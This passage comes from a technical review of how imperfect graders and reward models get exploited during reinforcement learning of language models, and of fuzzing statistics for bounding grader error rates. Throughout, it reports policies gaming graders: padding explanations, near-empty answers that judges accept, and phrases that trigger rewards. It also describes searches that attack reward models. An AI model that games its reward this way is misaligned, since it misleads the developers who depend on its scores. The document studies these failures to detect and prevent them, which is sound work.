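Most of these studies measure true quality with another model or a small group of annotators. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* instead uses a task whose true reward a program can compute. An access policy uses ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, to decide whether to allow or block an action. A language model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can check them all and list every minimal set of features that determines the decision.

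The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the cited features that matter) and recall (the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites). If three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five others, recall is 1, precision is 3/8, and the reward is 0.55. An explanation that cites only the three scores 1. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives both explanations the maximum score.

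The researchers built seven flawed graders, including that one, and audited each on explanations with known features. Selection error is the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. They then used the graders to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

| Grader used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
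|---|---|---|
| Exact grader | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Checks recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Uses a language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

At the end of the first run, the sufficiency grader's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. A grader that measures only recall also rewards padding. The researchers call such graders optimistic because on average they score explanations above their true value. The grader that checked only the decision did less harm despite its higher selection error. It gave nearly every response full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal.

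A selection error is therefore most dangerous when the grader is optimistic and the policy can easily produce the behaviour that the grader overrates. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten runs, compared with exact training, and the loss was more than two standard errors in seven of them. The loss was smaller in the repeats, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and five attempts to explain the difference failed.

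The harmless result for the judge comes from a single run in which Claude Haiku only identified which features an explanation cited, and a formula did the rest of the grading. This is some evidence for limiting a judge to a small factual question, but very little evidence about judges that decide whether a whole response is correct.

### Patching and retraining

A developer can usually fix an answer checker by changing a few lines, but a learned grader has no faulty line to change, and its errors may be too numerous to block one by one. Lyu and colleagues simulated blocking a single error in four runs by adding a rule that rejected one degenerate pattern. In all four, the policy exploited a different pattern. They had taught the policy all 14 patterns in advance, so alternatives were available, but the experiment shows that a single rule may achieve little.

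Retraining the grader on the errors that a search has found can work better, because the network may generalise from them. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 existing examples and trained two new judges. The judges accepted almost none of the ten near-empty responses, though none of the ten had appeared among the fragments. The smaller judge also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses (a kappa of 0.90). The larger judge still accepted a single punctuation mark about 5% of the time on one dataset. Part of the improvement came from the 160,000 existing examples, since a judge trained on them alone was already much harder to fool than most general models.

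Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their successful attacks to a reward model's training data, retrained it from scratch, and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. The process took three times as much computing time as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

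Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This also made it more consistent under the other kinds of rewrite, which is good evidence of generalisation, but it had a cost:

| Type of prompt | Original pairs, before → after | Rewritten pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
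| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

The retrained model was less accurate on the original pairs in every category. On safety prompts, its accuracy on the rewritten pairs also fell, but by less, so the gap between the two narrowed. A developer who measured only that gap would have counted this as an improvement.

So the objection is right about individual patches but too pessimistic about retraining, which can remove a whole family of related errors. How far the repair extends is hard to predict. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics* found in its image experiments that retraining on failures from gradient-guided search did not repair those from coverage-guided search. Bukharin and colleagues' second round ended when one kind of search stopped working, and a different search might have kept finding errors.

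Further training can create new weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model as a judge, along with a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to grade answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary responses (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted one near-empty response on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. A developer who retrains a grader should repeat the whole search on the new version, including the tests that the old version passed.

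## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing?

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs". A fuzzer that runs for a year without exposing a fault has still tried only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and one of the untried inputs may be an exploit. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that such a search justifies no degree of confidence that the program is free of faults. Statistics cannot refute that argument, but it can support the weaker claim that a fault is unlikely to appear on the next input if that input comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

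### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n responses independently from a fixed source, submits them to a grader, and correctly judges every verdict. Let p be the probability that a draw reveals a wrong acceptance. All n draws will be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean search would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

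Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean draws, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. After only three clean attempts the approximation is inaccurate, so the exact formula is needed, and it gives 63%. The hardening loop of Zeng and colleagues ends after three failed attacks, which can't establish a lower limit than that.

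The 95% means that a tester who always uses this method will set the limit too low in at most 5% of cases. This guarantee does not hold for a developer who patches a grader and retests it until one version passes. If ten versions in a row are each bad enough to have only a 5% chance of a clean search, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 40%.

A rate of 0.1% can still matter in training. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a policy wrote 256 responses per step, which would be 76,800 in 300 steps. At that rate, about 77 responses would earn an undeserved reward, even if the policy never learned to produce more of them.

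The number of useful draws is often smaller than the number of responses graded. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 responses were correct. A grader can't wrongly accept a correct response, so only the other 300 tested for wrong acceptances, and the grader may still accept up to about 1% of incorrect responses. The limit is also about 1% if the tester made the 3,000 responses by rewording 300 originals in ten ways each and the grader treats all ten versions alike.

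The source of the inputs also matters. The formula gives a limit of 3.7% for the 80 wrong tool calls that Ray gave to jsonschema, but none of those calls parsed, so the limit applies only to calls that don't parse.

### Species that appear only once

The rule of three depends only on the number of inputs drawn. Two searches that each find no failures in 3,000 inputs get the same upper limit on the failure rate, even if one reached no new code after its first hundred inputs and the other was still reaching new code at the end. The tester has more reason to continue the second search.

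STADS, short for Software Testing as Species Discovery, is a statistical framework that uses this extra information. Böhme borrowed it from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and finds many species only once can infer that many others remain unseen. In STADS, each test input is like a captured insect, and its species are whatever the tester records about it, such as the branches it executes or the bug it triggers. Lee and Böhme call these species classes. They define three quantities for the next input after n inputs:

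- the residual risk r is the probability that it reveals a bug not yet found,
- the discovery probability m is the probability that it shows at least one new class, and
- the coverage rate U is the expected number of new classes it shows.

These always satisfy

r ≤ m ≤ U.

Each bug counts as a class, so an input that reveals a new bug also reveals a new class, and r cannot exceed m. U can be much larger than m because one input may reveal many new classes. If one input in 100 reaches new code, and each of those inputs reaches 500 new branches, m is 1% and U is 5.

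All three quantities depend on inputs that nobody has drawn yet, so a tester has to estimate them. The usual method comes from wartime codebreaking. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that the German navy's Enigma keys included three-letter groups from a secret book. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that the codebreakers had not yet seen. He and his assistant I. J. Good estimated this probability as

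(number of groups seen exactly once) / (number of messages).

The Fuzzing Book tests the estimate in a simulation. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new group.

This works because any of the messages could have arrived last. If it had, it would have been new only if no other message used its group. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore the share of messages whose group appears exactly once.

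The estimate is slightly too high on average, because the argument treats each message as the last of n, but the tester wants to know about message n + 1. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a formula for this error when all classes are equally likely. With 100 classes and 100 draws, the true probability averages 36.6% and the estimate averages 37.0%.

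### Counting runs instead of classes

A message uses one group, but a test input usually executes many branches, so dividing the number of classes seen once by n estimates the coverage rate U. This rate can be much higher than the discovery probability.

Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program. Most inputs follow a path of 20 to 30 blocks of code, but a rare input enters another region and executes about 1,000 blocks. The fuzzer first reaches that region on run 100.

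| Runs | Classes seen once | Runs containing a class seen once | Good-Turing estimate | Dependency-aware estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

A single run raises the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. The dependency-aware estimate instead counts the runs that contain at least one class seen once and divides by n. It rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, because the thousand new blocks all came from one run. As with the messages, a run placed last would show something new only if it contained a class that no other run contains.

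The idea comes from Ma and Chao, who developed it for Chinese poems, in which certain characters tend to occur together. Lee and Böhme made it practical for fuzzing. For each run that finds new classes, their version keeps those classes as a group, and it removes a class when a later run repeats it. It then counts the groups that are not empty, without having to store the coverage of every run.

Lee and Böhme presented the method in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. They tested it on eight programs from FuzzBench, with coverage feedback turned off so that the source of inputs stayed fixed. To find the true discovery probability at any point, they ran as many more inputs as they had already run and counted how many showed something new. The new estimate's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's.

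The difference greatly affects when a tester stops. For the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The dependency-aware estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate after almost six hours. If we leave out one program on which both estimates did badly, a tester using the dependency-aware estimate would stop 17% late in the median case, compared with 127% late using Good-Turing.

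Both estimates greatly overestimate the residual risk, because most newly reached code contains no bug. On four programs with known crashes, the Good-Turing estimate was on average about 125 to 3,600 times the true risk, depending on the program, and the dependency-aware estimate was about 40 to 350 times the true risk. Lee and Böhme describe this as an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude, but the errors they report for each program show an improvement by a factor of 3 to 20. A tester who relies on either estimate will tend to search for too long, which is safer than stopping too early.

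### When the search learns

The estimates above assume that every input comes from the same source. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias.

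Suppose the program that crashes on "bad!" is part of a larger program. On its millionth run, the fuzzer produces "bad?", which reaches a new branch. If every other class has appeared at least twice, only one run contains a class seen once, so both estimates are one in a million. But the fuzzer can now mutate "bad?", and each mutation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing "bad!". The true risk is almost a thousand times the estimate, because most of the million runs came from seeds that had little chance of causing the crash.

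Good-Turing overstates the risk when the source is fixed, but it can greatly understate the risk in a coverage-guided search. Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing systematically understate it in such searches. An engineer who relies on them might need to search orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. In *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, Liyanage (2021) reports the same problem in experiments with libFuzzer and shows analytically that the bias shrinks as the search continues. The original STADS study, however, had found reasonably low bias when running AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months.

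Researchers have tried to correct the estimates. The Reset estimator counts only the classes seen once since the fuzzer last added a seed. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how often the fuzzer chooses that seed. Lee and Böhme compared these with a dependency-aware version of Mean Local on the same eight programs, this time with coverage feedback turned on:

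| Estimator | Typical error in the discovery probability |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | about 70 times too high |
| Dependency-aware Mean Local | about 33 times too high |

The dependency-aware version's estimate was about twice the true value for SQLite but several hundred times too high for two other programs. One reason is that Mean Local assigns a new seed a very high probability of revealing something until the fuzzer has tried it. The two Mean Local estimators err on the side of caution, but relying on the Reset estimator could lead a tester to stop far too early.

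Other searches for grader mistakes also adapt. Ray's search mutated the outputs that fooled the weak grader, and language-model attackers often read summaries of their failed attempts. The attempts in these searches are not independent draws from one source, so the tester can't apply the rule of three to the whole sequence.

The tester can solve this problem by ending the adaptive search, fixing the seeds and settings it produced, and drawing a new batch of inputs without feedback. For a language-model attacker, this means starting each new attempt from the same prompt, which can include everything learned so far. If 3,000 fresh draws reveal no faults, the 0.1% limit applies to that fixed source of inputs. The earlier search still helps because it makes the source better at finding faults, so a clean result is more informative.

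The limit still applies only to searchers no better than the one used. *STADS* and its successors estimate what the same fuzzer would find next. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as covering an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency. A policy draws its responses from a different distribution than the fuzzer's, so the estimate does not directly apply to it.

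### How much a longer search would add

A tester may also want to know how much code the search could still reach. Ecologists estimate the total number of species as

S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number seen so far, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If many species have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the sample is probably missing a lot. In an example from The Fuzzing Book, a fuzzer had found 66 distinct execution traces in Python's HTML parser after 200,000 inputs. The formula predicted a total of 73.2. After another 200,000 inputs, the fuzzer had found 72.

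Such predictions are hard to check for larger programs, because nobody knows how much of their code is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a consistency test. Testers often group inputs into batches and record the coverage of each batch. In theory, the batch size should not affect the estimated total, so an estimate that changes with batch size is unreliable.

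Earlier studies found that the estimates are systematically too low for coverage-guided fuzzers. One proposal is to wait until the number of classes seen exactly once (f₁) equals the number seen exactly twice (f₂), by which time coverage feedback supposedly adds little. If all classes are equally likely, this happens when each has appeared twice on average, and the number of unseen classes is then half of f₁. Real programs have some very common classes and many rare ones, so the rule may fail.

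*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, February 2026) sets out two experiments to test the proposal. One compares the estimates from AFL++ with and without coverage feedback, which should agree if the bias has disappeared. The other uses ten generated parsers whose reachable code is known in advance. The paper is a registered report, which commits researchers to their methods before they have results.

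Researchers also predict how quickly discoveries will slow down. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues forecast the coverage rate so that a tester can plan to stop when it falls below, for example, ten new branches per 15 minutes. Liyanage found that the discovery probability roughly follows a power law, under which each tenfold increase in inputs divides the probability by about the same factor, so it keeps falling but never reaches zero. A power law fitted to the first 10,000 of a billion inputs explained over 97% of the variance for most programs.

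These forecasts can help a tester decide how long to fuzz the formula parser inside a maths checker. They don't help with the 5/4 checker, because two inputs are enough to cover all of its code.

### Predicting the largest disagreement

If a differential test measures the size of each difference, the tester can use extreme value theory to estimate how much larger the differences might become. This branch of statistics is also used to predict events such as hundred-year floods.

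Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to a fuzzer that looks for information leaks in Java programs. The fuzzer runs a program twice with the same public input and different secrets, such as two passwords, and counts the instructions executed. A large difference could let an attacker infer the secret from the running time. The method has four steps:

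1. Run the fuzzer until the largest differences pass a statistical test of stability.
2. Choose a high threshold and keep only the differences above it.
3. Fit a distribution to those differences.
4. Use the distribution to predict the largest difference in the next n runs.

The distribution has a parameter for the shape of its tail. If this parameter is negative, the differences have a maximum. If it is zero, the tail extends forever but thins quickly enough to allow a prediction over a limited number of runs. If it is positive, very large differences remain too likely for any useful limit, and the method uses the largest difference seen so far instead.

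In one example, the largest difference in the first 3,226 runs was 69 instructions. The method predicted a maximum of 73 over the next 20,000 runs, with a 95% interval from 48 to 99. The observed maximum was 96, inside the interval but well above the prediction. The average prediction was too high on all nine larger Java benchmarks, by 33% to 207%, and too low on six of the 14 smaller ones, by 3% to 19%.

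This fuzzer also learns as it runs, so the differences are not independent. Baez and colleagues assume that the search eventually stabilizes, and they resample blocks of consecutive runs to allow for the remaining dependence. They describe this as a practical mitigation. They also say the model predicts only what the current search would find, not the program's true worst case.

The method would suit two reward models that score the same responses. It could estimate whether further searching is likely to find a much larger gap between their scores, although someone would still have to judge whether the gap comes from a mistake. It adds much less for graders that only pass or fail a response, because all their disagreements are the same size. Baez and colleagues suggest modelling the time between failures instead, but this can't be done for a search that finds no failures.

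### Wrong acceptances in code already covered

A fuzzer runs both branches of the 5/4 checker many times within seconds. No class has then been seen only once, so the Good-Turing and dependency-aware estimates of the discovery probability are both zero. Lee and Böhme avoid this by replacing a count of zero with one, which gives an estimate of 1/n. The probability of reaching new code is in fact zero, but the probability of a wrong acceptance is not, because "15/4" follows the same path as "5/4". If the classes are only branches, the discovery probability is therefore not an upper limit on the risk of a wrong acceptance.

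The inequality r ≤ m holds again if wrong acceptances are counted as separate classes. The Fuzzing Book proves it this way, dividing the inputs that follow each path into those that expose a fault and those that don't. The first "15/4" would then belong to a new class, even though it follows a path already seen.

Splitting the classes does not change the estimate after a clean search. Every input so far belongs to a harmless class, and the fuzzer has seen each harmless class many times, so there are still no classes seen exactly once. Suppose that one draw in 3,000 reveals a wrong acceptance. A search of 3,000 draws will miss it 37% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. Good-Turing is nearly right on average over all searches, but that average includes searches that find the fault once, and a tester with a clean result knows theirs was not one of them.

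The rule of three is therefore a better guide for a small grader. After the same 3,000 clean draws, it puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate, three times the true rate in this example. Good-Turing is more conservative for a large parser, where many classes have usually appeared exactly once and new code is far more common than new bugs.

### Wrong acceptances that nobody notices

Both kinds of limit also require an oracle. Böhme claims a guarantee only for vulnerabilities that the tester's tools can detect. If a harness detects only crashes, 3,000 clean draws put the 5/4 checker's crash rate below about 0.1%, but the checker could still have accepted a wrong answer on every draw. Similarly, if two graders agree on 3,000 outputs, the tester can put an upper limit on how often they disagree, but not on how often both are wrong.

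An imperfect oracle gives a weaker limit. If it detects a wrong acceptance with probability s, then each draw reveals one with probability s × p, and the limit on p becomes 3/(s × n). The language-model judge that Bercovich and colleagues tested caught 44% of exploits when it was given only the attacker's actions and their results. With that judge, 3,000 clean draws would give a limit of 0.23% instead of 0.1%.

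This calculation assumes that the judge has the same chance of noticing every exploit. A judge could average 44% by catching every faked output and missing every answer disguised as an instruction. No number of draws would then put an upper limit on how often the second kind occurs. Someone would also have to check and dismiss each of the judge's false alarms before the search could count as clean.

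While attacks are still succeeding, a tester could apply Good-Turing to the exploits. Suppose 200 independent attacks from a fixed prompt turn up 12 kinds of exploit, three of which appear only once. The chance that the next attack reveals a new kind is about 3/200, or 1.5%. The classes are now kinds of exploit, which are what the tester cares about, and a failed attack only adds to the number of attempts. But the estimate depends on how finely someone divides exploits into kinds, and the developer has to start counting again after changing the grader.

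### Seeding known defects

Defect seeding tests the search rather than the grader. A developer makes several copies of a grader, introduces one known defect into each, and runs the usual search on them without revealing where the defects are. The share of defects that the search reports estimates its detection rate. A defect counts as missed if an input triggers it but the oracle doesn't flag it, so the estimate, unlike any measure of coverage, reflects the quality of the oracle as well as the inputs.

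The computer scientist Gerald Weinberg described the idea in 1970. It came from an American air-defence system that placed artificial aircraft on radar screens and recorded how many the operators spotted. Harlan Mills of IBM later used seeded bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. If a search is equally good at finding both kinds, then

real defects in total = real defects found × (seeded defects / seeded defects found).

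If a search finds 16 of 20 seeded defects and 4 real ones, the estimated total of real defects is 4 × 20/16 = 5, so one remains. If the search finds no real defects, the estimate is always zero, even when the search found only 2 of the 20 seeded ones. The detection rate for seeded defects is then the more useful result.

A search with an 80% detection rate has a 20% chance of missing a single real defect and, if it finds each defect independently, a 4% chance of missing both of two. A tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the grader had one such defect should lower that to about 17% after a clean search. Unlike the rule of three, this calculation gives a probability that a defect exists, but the result depends on the tester's initial 50%.

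Twenty seeded defects give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the search finds 16 of them, the 95% interval for the rate is 56% to 94%. If it finds all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of similar defects, by the same formula as for clean draws.

The detection rate also depends on the searcher. The best model that Jing and colleagues tested found about twice as many planted bugs as the worst, so a search that found nothing would be much less reassuring if the worst model had run it.

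All of these calculations assume that seeded defects are as hard to find as real ones. Weinberg conceded that nobody can imitate real bugs as well as an air-defence system can imitate real aircraft. The HumanEval tests caught nearly all of Kiele and colleagues' rule-based mutants but missed most of the mutants designed to get past them, so a developer who seeded only rule-based defects would greatly overrate the tests.

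Another problem arises when the same person writes both the defects and the search, as Ray did. A harder test would use defects chosen by someone else, or put back real ones that developers have since fixed, provided that nobody used them to design the search. Even the real defects may be too easy to find, because someone has already found them.

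## Does a clean search still hold once a model trains against the grader?

A clean search puts an upper bound on the grader's error rate for inputs from the source the tester sampled. During training, the inputs come from the policy, which changes with every update.

Let E be the set of responses that the grader wrongly accepts. Suppose the policy is at most k times as likely as the searcher to write any given response in E. Then

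P(policy writes a response in E) ≤ k × P(searcher writes a response in E).

With k = 50, the 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean draws becomes 5% for the policy. If E contains a response that the policy might produce but the searcher never would, no value of k works, so the search gives no limit. For example, the repaired 5/4 checker passed a test of all 999,000 fractions in the form "The answer is n/d.", but it still accepts a response that lists every fraction from 1/4 to 20/4, which the test's generator could never produce.

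A tester can avoid the mismatch by drawing responses from the policy itself before training starts, which makes k equal to 1. But k won't stay at 1, because every response in E gets the reward and training makes rewarded responses more probable.

### A rare exploit in a long training run

Suppose the policy writes a certain exploit once in 100,000 draws. A tester who samples 3,000 responses has a 97% chance of never seeing it. If training draws a million responses, the chance that the exploit appears at least once is

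1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%,

and it appears ten times on average. To put the 95% limit as low as one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 clean draws.

The effect of a sampled exploit on training depends on how many other responses in its group pass. If the exploit is the only one of eight responses to pass, its advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65. If four honest responses also pass, its advantage falls to +0.77, and if all seven others pass, it is zero. Exploits are therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

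Suppose the run has 1,000 steps of 1,000 responses each, so the exploit first appears around step 100. If its probability then doubles every 100 steps, it reaches about 0.5% by the end, or five responses per step. The doubling is an assumption, and the exploit may appear a few times without becoming more common, as in the control runs by Lyu and colleagues.

### What a larger budget finds

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much a search gains from more machines by running two coverage-guided fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes about twice as many machines. On one benchmark, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine finds in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding more bugs in the same time takes far more machines, because each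 doubling adds only about the same number of new bugs.

If each input has probability p of triggering a bug, a search of n inputs finds that bug with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to zero when n is far below 1/p and close to one when n is far above it. If a program's bugs have probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 4,000 and so on, a search of 1,000 inputs will probably find the first. Each doubling of the search finds roughly one more, so finding ten more takes about ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many inputs.

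To illustrate this, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. By their rule, an attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most five more. They give an attacker with 5 million machines at most a 15% chance of finding one. That looks too low, since five bugs for a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

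A developer who searches 3,000 responses and then trains on a million gives the policy 333 times as many draws as the search had, or a little over eight doublings. If each doubling turned up one new exploit, the policy would find about eight that the search had missed, and doubling the search budget would remove only one of them. So a developer with a fixed budget gains more from better inputs than from more inputs. A known exploit that seems rare is also risky to leave in place, since a policy with 333 times as many draws per day will reach it 333 times sooner.

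The rule assumes a long tail of ever rarer bugs. If a small grader has only one exploit left, doubling the draws nearly doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance is high. Böhme and Falk also assumed that all machines receive each new seed immediately. When they ran 32 fuzzers without sharing seeds, these scaled little better than black-box fuzzers. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem because every response comes from the same updated weights.

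### Random errors and persistent errors

How much a policy gains by finding a grader's mistake depends on whether the grader repeats it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, while flipping test results at random. In their main experiment, they used one random draw to decide whether to invert the results for a whole group of responses, and drew again the next time the same problem came up.

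With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean score of 89.0%. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The intervals are wide. At 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Inverting every reward in a group changes each advantage A to −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

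(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 20%, the average update still points in the right direction with 60% of its strength. Flipping the results of individual responses did more harm because it changes their order within the group.

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained against a grader with random errors still improves if the grader accepts a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones, and the errors then mainly change how fast it learns. They can still lower the final score when training time is limited. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report from these experiments, the two shares differed by 0.3. The model solved 16.0% of the problems when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8% with a clean grader.

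These results don't carry over to a bug in a grader, which accepts the same wrong response every time. Plesner and colleagues say they did not establish robustness to persistent biases, and one of their runs suggests that such biases can do harm. When a 4-billion-parameter judge replaced the tests, its rewards kept rising while the true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%. A 30-billion-parameter judge did much better, reaching 87.1%.

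Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a planted error becomes less reliable. Their models trained on sums collapsed when the word "python" always earned the reward. When the word earned the reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models ignored the word and learned almost normally, probably because a correct sum always earned the reward.

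They then trained 51 copies of one model, each with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed the reward. For each phrase they first measured how common it was and whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than the others in their group. They call the second quantity the conditional advantage. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
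|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompany correct work spread even when they start out less common, and the true score then stalls. A common phrase that accompanies bad work can ruin the model. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions. Less common phrases that accompany bad work tend to disappear as the model learns to answer correctly. Even the rare phrases started out in about one response in twenty, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits that start at one in 100,000.

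The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Learning stalled when the grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Accepting errors in only one direction halved the range of accepted errors but led to a worse result, apparently because the reward then pushed the model consistently in that direction.

The same bug can also ruin one policy's training without affecting another's. A small instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" in a run of up to 128,000 responses, so the bug did not affect what it learned. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per response would have a 28% chance of never appearing in 128,000 responses.

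### When wrong acceptances grow

Moya and colleagues derive a condition under which errors persist. They assume a fixed grader that never rejects correct work, and they replace the random steps of training with a smooth path that follows the exact gradient of the average reward.

Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let g, h and n be the directions in which changing the weights most increases the log-probability of a correct response, a wrongly accepted one and a rejected one. Then q grows exactly when

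(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. This could happen when a policy learns the required answer format, if the format alone is enough for the grader to accept a wrong answer. The second term is never negative. It reflects how much accepted errors reinforce themselves, in proportion to their share.

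Suppose the first term is −0.2 and ‖h − g‖² is 1. The share of wrong acceptances then shrinks if q is below 20% and grows if q is above 20%, and this growth strengthens the second term. The directions change during training, so a policy can cross the threshold. In a simulation, reward and correctness both rose when q started at 10%. When q started at 30%, reward kept rising, but correctness rose at first and then fell. When q started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

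They also tested a small language model on replacing a string of digits according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were correct but the beginning was wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Before those rounds, they had trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were exploits, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a common exploit but not how a policy discovers a rare one.

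Moya and colleagues also extend their proof about the training record from detecting accepted errors to correcting them. No correction that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, because the record would be the same if the accepted errors and correct responses swapped roles. Information from outside the record removes this limit. When they checked the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust the updates, the model ended with 95.2% of its responses correct.

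### Training on a leaky test suite

The errors in these experiments were artificial, and most were easy to trigger. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the errors of a test suite that people really use, with the plan and success criteria fixed in advance. Zhang trained the main model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, five times with each of two graders, and kept everything else the same. One grader ran the original tests, about three per problem. The other ran only the extra tests from the EvalPlus project's MBPP+, about 105 per problem.

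Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the model and ran both the original and the extra tests on them. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests, out of those that pass the original ones. Rewarded errors are defined the same way, but on programs the model writes during training.

This audit predicted well where rewarded errors would occur. The rank correlation between a problem's leakiness and its later share of rewarded errors was 0.80, and it hardly changed after Zhang controlled for difficulty. On the 77 problems with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 problems.

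A program can fail an extra test without being wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded errors under written rules and found that 47.6% were truly wrong code, with an interval of 36% to 61%. In most of the rest, the extra tests were at fault or the program was correct but too slow. In one problem, the program must check whether the brackets in an expression balance, and an extra test uses an empty string, which the description doesn't cover. That test alone accounted for 60 of the problem's 81 rewarded errors. Earlier versions of the rules gave overall figures of 68.8% and then 59.9%, so the result depends a good deal on how carefully someone looks for other explanations for a failure.

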